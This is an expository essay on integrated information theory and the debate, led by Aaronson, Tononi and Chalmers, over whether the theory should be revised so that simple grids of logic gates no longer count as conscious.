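# Could integrated information theory be revised to exclude trivial systems?

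## Integrated information theory and the simple systems it counts as conscious

Integrated information theory (IIT) is a theory of consciousness that the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi put forward in 2004 and has revised several times since. A creature is conscious, in the sense used here, if there is something it is like to be that creature, whether it is looking at the sky, dreaming or in pain. Tononi starts from experience, whereas many other theories start from the brain or behaviour and look for the processes that accompany experience. He lists the features that he thinks every experience must have, then asks what a physical system would need in order to have matching features. According to IIT, a system is conscious to the degree that its parts form a single web of causes and effects that cannot be divided into separate pieces without losing something.

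IIT turns this idea into a calculation that applies to anything with interacting parts. As a result, large grids of identical logic gates (components that switch on or off by a fixed rule, depending on their inputs) appear to qualify as conscious, and a big enough grid appears to qualify as more conscious than a person, even though it does almost nothing. Some critics treat this result, the theory's best-known difficulty, as a refutation, while Tononi accepts it. A third option is to keep most of the theory and add a requirement that grids would fail, for example that a conscious system must represent the world around it, or represent itself. How promising that option is depends on why the grids qualify.

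### Axioms and postulates

In *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2023) start from the fact that experience exists, which nobody can coherently doubt because doubting is itself an experience. They then identify five properties, called axioms, that they take to be true of every conceivable experience. They match each axiom to a postulate, which is a requirement on the physical system that supports the experience. They state all the postulates in terms of cause–effect power because they equate physical existence with the ability to have effects and be affected.

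| | Axiom: every experience… | Postulate: the system's cause–effect power… |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsicality | exists for itself | must operate within the system |
| Information | is specific, this experience and no other | must select one particular cause state and one particular effect state |
| Integration | is a whole, irreducible to separate experiences | must belong to the units as a whole, irreducible to separate subsets |
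| Exclusion | is definite, with a border | must belong to one definite set of units, the most irreducible one |
| Composition | has structure, made of distinctions and relations between them | must have structure, made of causes and effects of subsets of units, which overlap |

Their example is a person waking up in a bedroom with white walls. The experience exists for that person, and it is this experience and no other. The left and right sides of the room appear together in a single experience. The scene includes the wall in front but not the wall behind. It also has related parts, such as a body on a bed and a bed in a room.

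Albantakis and colleagues hold that the postulates are both necessary and sufficient for consciousness. For simple systems, the sufficiency claim is the one that matters, because it implies that any system that meets the postulates is conscious, whatever else it lacks.

### From a table of probabilities to a conscious system

The calculation starts from a table of transition probabilities. For every state an experimenter could put the system in, the table gives the probability of each possible next state. Two units that can each be on or off have four joint states, so their table has four rows and four columns. The calculation uses no other information about the system, such as its material, purpose or history.

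The next step is to choose a candidate, meaning some set of units within the larger system, and to treat everything outside it as a fixed background. One then asks how strongly the candidate's present state s points to a particular next state s′. The measure is called intrinsic information, and on the effect side it is

p(s′ | s) × log₂ [ p(s′ | s) / p(s′) ],

where p(s′ | s) is the probability that s leads to s′, and p(s′) is the average probability of s′ over all the states from which the candidate might have started. The logarithm measures how far the present state raises the probability of s′ above chance. The factor in front, called selectivity, reduces the score when the system might go to many different states. The state s′ with the highest score is the candidate's effect state. A parallel calculation runs backwards in time to find a cause state, and there the factor in front is the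 probability of that past state given the present one. It is low when many different pasts would have led to the same present.

Then comes the test of integration. One cuts the candidate into parts by replacing the signals that cross the cut, in one direction or both, with random noise, and works out how much of the intrinsic information is lost:

φ = p(s′ | s) × log₂ [ p(s′ | s) / p_cut(s′ | s) ],

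with negative values set to zero. The smaller of the cause-side and effect-side losses counts. Some cut will do the least damage relative to the number of connections it could sever, and the loss across that cut is the system's integrated information, φs. If some part of the system only sends signals to the rest, or only receives them, there is a cut that costs nothing and φs is zero. Every purely feed-forward system, in which signals pass from input to output and never return, therefore scores zero.

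Many overlapping sets of units can have a φs above zero. Under the exclusion postulate, only the set with the highest value, called a complex, is conscious. In one of the paper's examples, three units together have a φs of 0.13 and one of them alone has 0.04, but a pair among them has 0.17, so the pair is the complex. The search for complexes then continues among the remaining units.

In the last step, IIT describes the complex's experience. Every subset of its units that has an irreducible cause and an irreducible effect within the complex counts as a distinction. A relation holds among several distinctions when their causes or effects fall on the same units in the same states. The distinctions and relations together make up the cause–effect structure, which IIT identifies with an experience. Version 4.0 uses φs to determine which set of units is conscious. It measures how conscious that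 set is with Φ, the integrated information summed over all the distinctions and relations.

A system's integrated information (φs) and the Φ of its cause-effect structure can differ greatly. Albantakis and colleagues compare networks of six units in the same state. A ring in which each unit copies its neighbour forms a complex with a φs of 1.74, but only its single units have distinct causes and effects, and its Φ is 7.65. A more densely wired lattice of six units has 27 distinctions and more than 1.5 million relations, and its Φ is 11,452.

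Φ does not depend on what a system accomplishes. The same paper describes three small circuits that do the same job, counting eight inputs and then switching on an output. One has a Φ of 21.01 and another has 3.64, while the third has a φs of zero, meaning it is not integrated as a whole. Φ does not require activity either. In a five-unit network, switching one unit from on to off lowers Φ only somewhat from 22.26, whereas disabling that unit, so that it could not have switched on, lowers Φ to 3.35. Being idle and serving no purpose therefore does not disqualify a grid of gates from counting as conscious.

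### Two gates that copy each other

In *Illusionist Integrated Information Theory*, the philosopher Kelvin McQueen (2019) illustrates integration with two units, A and B, each of which copies the other's state at every step. If A is on and B is off, then at the next step A will be off and B will be on. The pair has four possible states, and its present state leaves only one possible next state, so the pair holds log₂ 4 − log₂ 1 = 2 bits of information about its own future. A's next state depends entirely on B, so A's present state by itself carries no information about it, and the same is true of B. Subtracting the parts' information from the whole's gives 2 − (0 + 0) = 2 bits of integrated information.

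McQueen uses a simplified form of an earlier version, IIT 2.0, and counts only information about the future. The full theory also includes information about the past and uses the smaller of the two values. For this pair, the 4.0 formulas happen to give the same figure as McQueen's. Severing both connections lowers the probability of the correct next state from 1 to 1/4, a loss of two bits, and severing one connection loses one bit. The loss per connection cut is the same in both cases, and version 4.0 uses the larger loss when there is a tie, so φs is 2.

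McQueen extends the example to split-brain patients, whose hemispheres have been surgically disconnected, by modeling each hemisphere as one copying pair. The four units together hold four bits of information about their future, but each pair accounts for two of those bits, so the whole adds 4 − (2 + 2) = 0 bits. IIT therefore counts two conscious systems and no third one made of both.

A critic might not object to a theory that gives a pair of switches a trace of experience, since two bits is very little. The more serious problem is that the theory doesn't limit how much integrated information a simple system can have.

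### Aaronson's matrix

In *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)* (2014), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson constructed a system that does only one simple calculation but whose integrated information, Φ, can be made arbitrarily large. He used an older definition of Φ than the one in version 4.0. To calculate it, he splits a system of n variables into two groups, A and B. He holds B's inputs at their current values, sets A's inputs at random, and measures the entropy of B's outputs, which is the number of bits of uncertainty passed from A to B. He then does the same in the other direction and adds the two figures. Very uneven splits would always give small totals, so he chooses the split with the lowest ratio of the total to the size of the smaller group. Φ is the total for that split.

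Aaronson's system has n variables, each holding a whole number from 0 to p − 1, where p is a prime well above n. All arithmetic is modulo p. At every step, the system multiplies its list of n numbers by a fixed n × n matrix. Aaronson starts with the Vandermonde matrix V, whose entry in row i and column j is i raised to the power j − 1. Multiplying V by a list of a polynomial's coefficients gives the polynomial's values at n points. Reed–Solomon codes, which correct reading errors on CDs and DVDs, use the same operation.

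For large enough p, every block one can pick from V has full rank, so it preserves as much information about its inputs as its dimensions allow. For any cut into A and B, the outputs in B are the sum of a fixed contribution from B's own inputs and a contribution from A through one block of the matrix. Since that block has full rank, random inputs in A spread B's outputs over as many values as the smaller group permits, and the entropy is min(|A|, |B|) × log₂ p bits. The reverse direction gives the same amount. Divided by the size of the smaller group, the total is 2 log₂ p for every possible cut.

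This perfection caused a technical problem. With all the cuts tied, the definition did not settle which one to use, and the undivided totals run from 2 log₂ p to n log₂ p. Aaronson therefore switched to a second matrix, W, which contains the first half of V's rows, each written twice. With n = 4, those rows are (1, 1, 1, 1) and (1, 2, 4, 8). If the current numbers are a, b, c and d, two of the variables become a + b + c + d at the next step and the other two become a + 2b + 4c + 8d. The cheapest cut keeps each pair of twins together. Random inputs on one side then produce two outputs on the other side that always equal each other, so only log₂ p bits get across, and the two directions add up to 2 log₂ p. For general n (a multiple of 4), each side of the cheapest cut has n/4 different rows, each direction carries (n/4) log₂ p bits, and

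Φ = (n/2) log₂ p.

That is half of the information the system can hold, and it grows in proportion to n. Aaronson estimated that with n around 10¹⁴ the figure would exceed any plausible upper limit for the human brain. He objected that the theory makes a polynomial evaluator more conscious than its designer and sets no limit on how conscious it could be. He had little objection to a theory that makes thermostats very slightly conscious.

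Aaronson argued that sparse networks, in which each component is wired to only a few others, could also have large Φ. He was answering the objection that no real machine has every component wired to every other, and that Φ might fall once one counts actual gates and wires. The expander graphs he used have n points on the left and n on the right. For some fixed ε above zero, any k points on the left connect to at least (1 + ε)k points on the right, or to all n of them. Such graphs exist even when each point has only three wires. One can place a simple gate at each point, such as an XOR gate, which switches on when an odd number of its inputs are on. Every large group of outputs then depends heavily on every large group of inputs. Low-density parity-check codes, another family of error-correcting codes, work in this way. This argument is looser than the one for the matrix, because Aaronson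 said he was confident that someone could build a sparse system with provably large Φ but did not work one out.

Another reply is that his systems have no feedback, since they only turn inputs into outputs and then stop. He addressed this by running the operation repeatedly, so that x becomes Wx, then W²x, and so on.

Aaronson allowed that a large Φ might be one of several necessary conditions for consciousness, and denied only that it is sufficient. A theory that added another condition could therefore accept his whole argument.

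### Grids and lines of gates

Tononi accepted the conclusion in a 14-page reply, which Aaronson discusses in *Giulio Tononi and Me*. Tononi said the expander graph was unnecessary because an ordinary two-dimensional square grid of XOR gates would be conscious too. His reasons concern what it is like to experience empty space.

Aaronson claimed that, by his own measure, a square grid of N gates has a Φ of about √N, while a single line of gates has a constant Φ regardless of its length. The grid has √N gates along each side, so a cut down the middle severs about √N connections, whereas cutting a line in two severs only one. A million gates in a grid would have a Φ of about a thousand, but a million in a row would have about the same Φ as a handful in a row. The grid's Φ shrinks relative to the total information in the system as the grid grows, but IIT measures consciousness by the absolute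 amount of Φ.

McQueen calculated that if the human cerebrum had a Φ of one billion, a square grid would need 10¹⁸ gates, a billion along each side, to match it. He attributes the figure for the brain to "some estimates" without citing one, so the calculation is best read as an illustration. The argument works for any finite figure, since √N exceeds it if N is large enough.

He also explains why the claim that the grid is conscious is harder to accept than a strange claim about brains. People who find it puzzling that brain tissue has experiences can attribute this to how little anyone yet knows about the brain. They can't do the same with the grid, because a sentence or two describes it completely, and it is still easy to imagine it having no experience at all.

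### Which parts survive in version 4.0

Tononi, the theory's founder, noted in his reply that Aaronson had not used version 3.0, then the latest, but treated this as minor. Tononi's verdict that a grid is conscious therefore applies to version 3.0, though the exchange includes no Φ value calculated for a grid under that version's rules. Version 4.0 differs further from the measure Aaronson used, and parts of his argument do not apply to it.

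The DVD player is no longer a counterexample, because a decoder that reads its input once and writes its output is a feed-forward system, which has a φs of zero. Running the repeated multiplication as a program would not provide a counterexample either. Zaeemzadeh and Tononi (2023), in *Upper bounds for integrated information*, state that computer architectures break down into many small complexes with trivial values of Φ, whatever functions they simulate. The counterexample now needs purpose-built hardware, with a physical unit for each variable and wires that carry the outputs back to the inputs.

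Version 4.0 also rules out the matrix W. This follows from the formulas, although Albantakis and colleagues do not discuss Aaronson's matrices. Because W repeats its rows, many different states lead to the same next state. With n = 4 and p = 101, every state that can occur has 101² = 10,201 possible predecessors. On the cause side, version 4.0 multiplies the loss from a cut by the probability of the selected past state, which here is 1/10,201, so φs for the whole system falls below 0.003. The original matrix V avoids this reduction because it is reversible, so each state has exactly one predecessor. Version 4.0 also has a rule that resolves the tie that affected V. Each unit that loses any of its inputs goes from a certain next value to a random one, a loss of log₂ p bits, and the tie rule picks the cut that does this to all n units. φs is therefore n log₂ p, twice the Φ that Aaronson obtained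 for W.

So a simple system can still be irreducible to an unlimited degree, and by IIT's criteria it is conscious. In version 4.0, how conscious it is depends on Φ. In the Vandermonde system every output depends on every input, so a single random input makes all the outputs random, and no group of units smaller than the whole has any effect of its own. The cause–effect structure then consists of a single distinction and at most one relation, between that distinction's cause and its effect. This structure is almost empty compared with that of the six-unit lattice, which has 1.5 million relations, and the claim that the matrix is more conscious than a human brain does not carry over to the newer measure.

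Version 4.0 of the theory, if anything, strengthens the case that grids have high integrated information. Zaeemzadeh and Tononi prove upper limits for the quantities in this version. For N units, φs can reach at most N(N − 1), the number of connections between different units. Their limit for Φ grows as N² × 2^(2^N), a double exponential, because any set of distinctions can in principle form a relation and the number of possible distinctions doubles with each added unit. They also examine which wiring brings a system close to the limit. Relations contribute most when distinctions that span the same number of units have the same integrated information, a regularity that a repeating pattern can provide but random wiring cannot. Distinctions also form more relations when their causes and effects cover more units. Zaeemzadeh and Tononi conclude that densely connected, grid-like systems are the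 candidates for high values.

This does not establish a result about XOR grids, because the limits are upper bounds for a system in its most favourable state. "Densely connected" may also require more than the four neighbours that a gate has in a plain square grid. Zaeemzadeh and Tononi compute no value for such a grid, and exact computation is infeasible for systems of any realistic size. They do calculate values for a seven-unit system that moves at each step to the nearest valid word of a Hamming code, because earlier work had proposed it as a good candidate for high integrated information. Hamming codes are error-correcting codes, much like the ones Aaronson started from.

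One can at least estimate φs for an XOR grid. If the grid is reversible, a cut down the middle removes an input from about √N gates on each side, and each of those gates loses one bit, so φs is again of the order of √N. Reversibility depends on the exact layout. If each gate reads only its immediate neighbours, a two-by-two grid maps its 16 states to just 4, while a two-by-three grid maps its 64 states to 64 different ones. The exclusion postulate would also rule out the whole grid if a patch inside it had a higher φs. The line of gates still has a low φs. The closest case in Albantakis and colleagues is the copying ring, whose φs does not increase as the ring gets longer.

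A formula that lowered the score of regular lattices in general would lower the cortex's score along with the grid's, because the brain region IIT singles out is itself a kind of grid. Zaeemzadeh and Tononi conjecture that the posterior-central cortex has an enormous Φ because it is a densely connected lattice, and they attribute the cerebellum's lack of consciousness to its division into weakly linked modules. Albantakis and colleagues describe the cortical lattice as made of specialised units that respond to different inputs, unlike the grid's identical gates. But the analysis of upper limits favours uniform wiring, so the theory as it stands provides no reason to score a lattice lower for being uniform.

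## The case for leaving the theory as it is

### An identity with no additional ingredients

Tononi does not want to lower the grid's score, because he thinks the score is right. His reasons start from an explanatory identity that Tononi and Boly (2025) propose in *Integrated Information Theory*: the cause–effect structure of a complex accounts for every property of an experience "with no additional ingredients". The properties in the axioms are essential, since every experience has them. All others, such as the blue of the sky or the pitch of a note, are accidental, since only some experiences have them. An accidental property must also correspond to something in the structure, such as a group of distinctions and the relations among them.

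If an experience is a cause–effect structure, as the theory holds, it must occur wherever that structure does, just as a glass that contains H₂O contains water. An added condition would break this identity if it concerned anything outside the structure. For example, a revised theory might also require a link to the outside world. Two grids could have the same wiring and be in the same state, with a camera that is sending no signal attached to only one of them. The camera only feeds into the grid, so it is not part of the complex, and the calculation gives both grids the same cause–effect structure. Yet under the revised theory, the grid with the camera could have an experience while the other had none. The structure would then be only one ingredient of an experience, and supporters would have to explain what the camera contributes.

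One could avoid this problem by placing the condition on the structure itself, for instance by requiring one part of it to model the rest. Two systems with the same structure would then always get the same verdict. Tononi and Boly would still have grounds to object, because the postulates are supposed to state what it takes for something to exist for itself, which they consider the same as being conscious. On their view, any structure that satisfies all the postulates must be conscious.

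A new postulate would also need an axiom that is true of every experience, and by Tononi and Boly's standards the obvious candidates are not. They write that one can conceive of, and even have, experiences with no notion of self. They also think an experience can lack emotion, spatial extension or the flow of time. A dreamer has experiences without interacting with the environment. In their account of perception, a stimulus triggers meanings that the structure already contains, and how well those meanings match the environment is a separate matter.

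This argument shows what the theory would lose by adding a condition, but it does not show that the list of axioms is complete. The philosopher David Chalmers, commenting on Aaronson's exchange with Tononi, suggested that the list omits the availability of experiences to a subject. Aaronson could not find a derivation of Φ from the postulates, and he asked why the formula kept changing if the postulates determined it. A defender can reply that each new formula expresses much the same requirements more accurately, whereas an added condition is a new requirement. But if the postulates do not fully determine the formula, they are a weaker basis for insisting that a particular system must be conscious.

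A better argument against adding a condition is that IIT already rules out many systems without appealing to common sense. Besides feed-forward networks, Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, rule out heaps of sand and groups of people, and they expect next to no experience in a digital computer, even one that faithfully simulates a human brain. These exclusions follow from the same postulates that admit the grid. A condition chosen only because grids fail it would have no basis in those postulates, and there would be little reason to trust it on cases that people find hard to judge.

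### The blank wall

Tononi's 2014 reply to Aaronson is titled *Why Scott should stare at a blank wall and reconsider*. In the passages Aaronson quotes, Tononi asks the reader to look at an empty surface and notice how much the experience contains. All the locations are present at once, and the viewer sees without effort that each is left or right of others, above or below them, and near or far. Even a field of a thousand by a thousand distinguishable points contains about 500 billion pairs, each with its own distance and direction. Tononi thinks people take this structure for granted because it is part of almost everything they experience.

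Tononi then argues that some physical mechanism must specify all these relations through its causal powers, and that a two-dimensional grid has the required powers. The causal relations hold whether the gates are on or off, so a grid with every gate off has them too. In his view, such a grid mainly creates space from its own perspective and only secondarily represents space to an outside observer.

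If he is right, the grid's simplicity, which McQueen stressed, matters less than it appears to. One sentence can also describe the view of a blank wall, yet that experience is full of relations. The claim about the grid also becomes narrower, because the experience would be of empty extension. Will, a commenter on Aaronson's post, observed that IIT and common sense both imply that a grid cannot feel pain or smell roses, so they differ only on whether it experiences space. Another commenter, Sid K, asked what would follow even if it did, since that would not make the grid morally important or allow anyone to communicate with it.

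A large enough grid would still count as more conscious than a person, and it is not obvious what "more" means here. *Consciousness and "Crazyism"*, in Scientific American, considers and rejects several possibilities. Defenders of IIT surely do not mean that the grid has ten times as many experiences as a person, or experiences ten times as loud. In version 4.0 of the theory, "more" means a higher Φ, and a grid could have a higher Φ than a brain while having only one kind of content, much as a blank sheet of paper can be larger than a painting. This reading makes the comparison with humans less alarming, but it also makes it less clear why Φ should measure how conscious something is.

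Aaronson first responded to the blank wall argument by saying that seeing a wall may feel like something even though being a wall does not. In a follow-up post, *Integrated Information Theory*, he agreed that Tononi would never make so crude an inference. In Chalmers's fairer reconstruction, the argument is that the grid shares certain properties with conscious systems, including structure, relationships and integrated information, that these properties are enough for consciousness, and that the grid is therefore conscious. The disputed step is the claim that these properties are enough, which Chalmers called a speculative inference from the observation that conscious systems have them. Staring at a wall can support that observation, but it cannot show that everything with the same structure has an experience.

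Aaronson also pointed out that looking at a rope is a structured experience, since a person sees a row of points ordered from left to right. If such structure is a reason to think that a grid of gates is conscious, he could not see why a line of gates should be any different. He expected Tononi to answer that a line has too little Φ, but later work by Tononi's group points to another answer.

### Two networks that do the same job

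In *Of maps and grids*, Grasso, Haun and Tononi (2021) simulated two visual systems that behave almost identically but have very different cause–effect structures. Each system has an eye with a row of seven receptors, a "brain" of seven units, and four muscle units that turn the eye. Each brain unit receives signals from one receptor and from itself. In one system, the grid, each brain unit also receives weak signals from its immediate neighbours, while the other, the map, lacks these lateral connections.

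A brain unit adds up its active inputs, with a weight of 1 for its own previous state, 0.4 for its receptor and, in the grid, 0.075 for each neighbour. If the total is x, the unit will be on at the next step with probability

x⁵ / (0.63⁵ + x⁵).

A unit that is off has about a 9% chance of switching on when only its receptor is active. One active neighbour raises this to about 20%, but if the receptor is inactive, one active neighbour has about a 1 in 40,000 chance of switching the unit on. The lateral connections speed up a response that the receptor has started but almost never start one themselves.

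Both systems typically turn to face a bright dot at the edge of their view within 50 time steps. When Grasso and colleagues let a dot wander across the field, the two systems' muscle responses to each receptor correlated at 0.97. An observer could read the dot's position from the brain units about equally well in either system. The researchers concluded that both systems represent space by any definition of representation.

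In the analysis of cause–effect structure, by contrast, the grid's seven brain units form a single complex with 79 distinctions. Each unit specifies one distinction on its own, and pairs that are adjacent or have one unit between them specify another 11. Pairs that are further apart share no inputs or outputs, so their causes and effects reduce to those of separate units. Larger groups follow a similar pattern, and 79 is the number of groups that have no gap wider than one unit. The map has no such groups and breaks down into seven single-unit complexes.

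Grasso and colleagues then compare the grid's distinctions with the experience of space. They describe the visual field as a canvas of overlapping regions, or "spots", of every size. Four properties make it feel extended, and each has a counterpart in the grid.

| Property | In the experience of space | In the grid's cause–effect structure |
|---|---|---|
| Reflexivity | every spot overlaps itself | a distinction's cause overlaps its effect |
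| Connection | where two spots partly overlap, the shared area is also a spot | where two distinctions partly overlap, a further distinction corresponds to the shared part |
| Fusion | two overlapping spots together make up another spot | a further distinction corresponds to the two together |
| Inclusion | a spot contains smaller spots or lies within larger ones | a distinction covers all that another covers, and more |

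Other features of space follow from these. For example, the distance between two points corresponds to the smallest distinction that covers both units. Grasso and colleagues report that a randomly wired network with the same number of units and connections as the grid lacks the four properties. The grid has them even when all its units are off.

The grid in this model is a single row of units, much like Aaronson's rope, and according to Grasso and colleagues it specifies a one-dimensional space. A line of suitable units would therefore experience a line, and Aaronson could no longer complain that IIT arbitrarily favours surfaces. But this adds an even simpler system to the list of conscious ones. The number of distinctions also grows quickly with the length of the row. If the pattern held, a row of 20 units would have 46,345, although the calculation shows only that a row of seven forms a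 single complex.

The map also represents the dot and acts on it, which matters to anyone who wants to add a condition to the theory. If felt space has the structure that Grasso and colleagues describe, lateral connections could explain that structure, but neither representing a position nor responding to it does. A companion paper, *Consciousness and the fallacy of misplaced objectivity* (Ellia, Hendren and colleagues, 2021), argues more generally that it is a fallacy to assume that science can and should account only for objective properties, such as behaviour and function, and leave out how experience feels.

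The model does not show that the grid feels anything, because Grasso and colleagues rely on IIT to infer an experience from a matching structure. A sceptic can accept the match and still say that the grid resembles felt space only as a musical score resembles a tune. One of their predictions shows how hard it would be to settle this from behaviour. If someone scrambled the connections from the receptors to the grid, and rearranged the connections to the muscles to compensate, the eye would move almost as before. But according to IIT, a smoothly moving dot would appear to jump from place to place.

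Defenders of the theory also cite evidence from patients. Damage to grid-like areas at the back of the cortex can remove part of space from both perception and imagination, often without the patient noticing, whereas damage to map-like circuits below the cortex affects visual experience only indirectly. This supports the idea that grids contribute something to human experience that maps do not. But these patients' cortical grids belong to a brain that also remembers, recognises things and monitors itself, so the evidence does not show what a grid could do on its own.

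### Clear cases and the Pretty-Hard Problem

There is no direct evidence about isolated grids, so the main argument against their being conscious is that it seems obvious that they are not. Aaronson argues that this intuition should carry a lot of weight. He sets aside what Chalmers calls the hard problem, which is to explain why any physical process comes with experience. He proposes a more modest task, the Pretty-Hard Problem, which is to find a theory of which physical systems are conscious that agrees with common sense wherever common sense provides an answer. He includes agreement with common sense in the definition because nobody can detect consciousness by experiment. Aaronson thinks that if a theory gets the clear cases wrong, there may be nothing else for it to get right.

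Aaronson compares clear cases of consciousness to the cases people use to calibrate a thermometer. If a new thermometer showed that boiling water was colder than ice, people would replace the thermometer, because by "heat" they mean whatever boiling water has more of than ice. The modern definition of heat in terms of molecular motion succeeded partly because it agreed with such cases and could then be extended to others. Aaronson counts himself and most other people as clearly conscious, and rocks, walls and Reed–Solomon codes as clearly not. A theory that got these cases right might be worth consulting about less clear ones, such as fetuses, coma patients or fish.

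Tononi objected that it was also once common sense that the Sun orbits the Earth. Aaronson answered that astronomers already agreed on what they were talking about, whereas consciousness researchers are still trying to settle what "consciousness" means. He added that he was far more confident that his toaster is not conscious than he was in any of IIT's postulates.

Chalmers disagreed about where the word "consciousness" gets its meaning. Some words, such as "chair", get their meaning from the things people apply them to, so people cannot be radically wrong about which things are chairs. He thinks "consciousness" gets its meaning from each person's acquaintance with their own experience. A solipsist who believes nobody else is conscious may be irrational, but means the same thing by the word as everyone else. So does someone who thinks electrons are conscious, and so does Tononi when he says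 grids are. The belief that a grid feels nothing is then a substantive claim about the world, and it could be false, as the belief in a flat Earth was.

Adam McKenty, another commenter, illustrated the difficulty with a kettle. Suppose that people could feel heat in only one object, an electric kettle. They would notice that it gets hot and gives off steam when someone plugs it in and switches it on. They might conclude that a frying pan can't be hot, since it has no plug or switch. Their beliefs would be fairly reliable for kettles and similar appliances but wrong about heat in general. Each person is in a similar position with consciousness, because they can directly observe only their own.

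Aaronson replied that the proper counterpart of heat is "apparent consciousness", meaning the kind of intelligent behaviour that ought to lead a reasonable person to infer that something is conscious. This preserves the comparison with the thermometer but weakens the objection to IIT, because Tononi can agree that a grid shows no intelligent behaviour and still claim that it has an experience.

Chalmers also proposed restating the Pretty-Hard Problem as the task of finding a theory that correctly identifies which systems have which conscious states, so that the aim would be to match the facts rather than people's intuitions. Aaronson accepted the new wording but argued that a theory that grossly violates intuition about clear cases still faces a severe and possibly insurmountable obstacle, because researchers currently have little else to judge it by.

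Chalmers seems to have the stronger argument about meaning. People can check the thermometer against ice because they can feel ice, but nobody can check what a grid feels. Aaronson's intuition therefore cannot refute IIT by definition, though it can still count as evidence. It is weaker evidence than the corresponding belief about other people. Someone who infers that other people are conscious relies on their close resemblance to a known case. Inferring that a grid is not conscious requires assuming that its differences from a person matter to consciousness, which is what the two sides disagree about.

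### The cerebellum

Tononi argues that we should test a theory of consciousness against established facts about the brain before testing it against intuitions. His main example is the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain with about 69 billion neurons, more than four times as many as the cerebral cortex. Surgeons can remove the cerebellum with little effect on consciousness, whereas removing the cortex abolishes it. Tononi attributes this difference to the lack of lateral connections between the cerebellum's modules.

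Aaronson considered Tononi's treatment of the cerebellum inconsistent. The cerebellum might have a rich consciousness of its own, separate from the one the cortex supports, and the patient would know nothing about it. Tononi presumably dismisses this idea as implausible, but he does not let his critics dismiss the conscious grid for the same reason. Aaronson argued that if a theory can be right that the cerebellum is not conscious, then IIT is wrong that the grid is conscious. He added that he would find a conscious cerebellum far easier to believe in than a conscious grid.

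A commenter named Matt defended Tononi by separating the question of whether the cerebellum contributes to the consciousness that patients can report from the question of whether it has a hidden experience of its own. Patients' reports show that it contributes little. IIT is supposed to identify which parts of a brain belong to a particular conscious system, so it can be right or wrong about that border even if the second question stays open. Aaronson replied that the cerebellum is evidence for IIT only if one can infer from its small contribution to reportable consciousness that it has no experience at all.

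Matt's defence works, but it limits what the cerebellum can show about IIT. The cerebellum supports IIT's explanation of why one part of the brain contributes to a person's reportable experience and another does not, but it does not show that integration is sufficient for consciousness in a system that cannot report anything. Tononi and Boly hold that the many small complexes outside the main one are not conscious in any meaningful way, but this claim follows from the theory and so does not independently support it.

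The rest of the case depends on simplicity. Chalmers thinks people should look for the simplest precise theory that predicts all the clear data, especially what they know of their own experience. If IIT turned out to be that theory, he could see no reason to reject it because of what it implies about grids. A version with an added condition would have to justify its extra complexity by explaining something about human experience that the original could not. Excluding grids would not be enough, because whether grids are conscious is not part of the clear data.

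This is the strongest reason to leave the theory as it is, but it is conditional. Chalmers did not think IIT had met his standard, because nobody could measure a person's complete brain state, calculate the experience the theory predicts, and compare it with the real one. Simplicity also doesn't justify keeping a theory if its rivals fit the human evidence better.

### The charge of pseudoscience

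The grid later became part of a public dispute about whether IIT is scientific. On 15 September 2023, 124 scholars posted an open letter calling the theory pseudoscience, as Scientific American's *Prominent Consciousness Theory Is Slammed as Bogus Science* reported. They were responding to publicity about experiments by the Cogitate Consortium, a group of laboratories that had tested some predictions associated with IIT. In passages quoted in Daily Nous' *The Study of Consciousness, Accusations of Pseudoscience, and Bad Publicity* (2023), the signatories praise the experimenters' skill but say the predictions had no real logical connection to the theory's core ideas.

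The signatories' first example of what the theory implies was that the inactive grid of logic gates could be more conscious than a human. They also mentioned organoids, which are small clusters of tissue grown in a dish, and human fetuses at very early stages of development. According to The Conversation's *Nobody knows how consciousness works*, they worried that public acceptance of IIT would affect the treatment of coma patients, AI regulation, stem-cell research and the abortion debate.

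These examples do not all count against the theory in the same way. Aaronson had listed fetuses and coma patients among the difficult cases, where people need a theory. The grid is the only one of the letter's examples that he treated as clear. He also drew a milder conclusion from it, calling IIT a serious and honourable attempt that had failed. The grid is at most evidence that IIT is false, which would not make the theory unscientific.

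Some critics of IIT rejected the letter for similar reasons. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel, who did his doctorate with Tononi and has published work on IIT's problems, felt obliged to defend the theory. In *Ambitious theories of consciousness are not "scientific misinformation"*, published in The Intrinsic Perspective, he objected to a large panel of experts declaring certain ideas misinformation. In *Two Levels of Integrated Information Theory*, Ruan and Li (2024) agreed that IIT has real problems and blamed much of the criticism on its leaning towards panpsychism, the view that consciousness is present throughout nature, but they did not think these problems made it pseudoscience.

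In March 2025, *Nature Neuroscience* published both sides of the dispute. IIT-Concerned, Klincewicz, Cheng and colleagues (2025) argued in *What Makes a Theory of Consciousness Unscientific?* that the core claims of IIT are untestable even in principle. Tononi and 21 colleagues, including Albantakis and Hoel, replied in *Consciousness or pseudo-consciousness?* (2025) that IIT explains consciousness in objective, testable terms. They attributed the hostility to a crisis in computational functionalism, the view that a system is conscious because of the computations it performs. Zimmer (2025), reporting for the *New York Times*, quoted their verdict that the original letter "had much fervor and little fact". In a third comment, *A science of consciousness beyond pseudo-science and pseudo-consciousness*, Gomez-Marin and Seth (2025) assessed the accusation critically and looked for lessons the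 field could draw from the clash.

The critics are right that nobody can test directly whether the grid is conscious. Researchers can test whether damage to a particular brain area changes what a person experiences, because the person can describe the change, but a grid cannot describe anything. Tononi can answer that scientists often accept consequences they cannot check if the theory behind them has done well elsewhere. For that answer to succeed, the evidence from brains would have to support the claim that experience is identical to cause–effect structure. Evidence that integration accompanies consciousness in humans would not be enough.

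Supporters of a theory with an added condition would say that the grid is not conscious, but they could not test that claim directly either.

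## A sixth axiom, and the forms an added condition could take

In a 2014 comment under Aaronson's post about Tononi's reply, Chalmers suggested that Tononi's axioms leave something out. This suggestion could give an added condition a better basis than the wish to exclude grids.

### From necessary to sufficient

Chalmers's reconstruction of Tononi's argument has four steps, with X standing for structure, integrated information and so on.

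1. The grid has properties X.
2. Conscious systems have properties X.
3. Having properties X is sufficient for consciousness.
4. Therefore, the grid is conscious.

Step 2 makes X a necessary condition for consciousness, and step 3 makes it a sufficient one. Step 3 does not follow from step 2, just as having a backbone does not make an animal a bird, even though every bird has one. Chalmers presumed that Tononi closes the gap by treating X as a full, or full enough, description of consciousness. The case that the grid is conscious is then only as strong as the case that the axioms leave nothing out. Someone who is sure that the grid feels nothing can instead accept the first two steps and conclude that X leaves out some key feature of consciousness.

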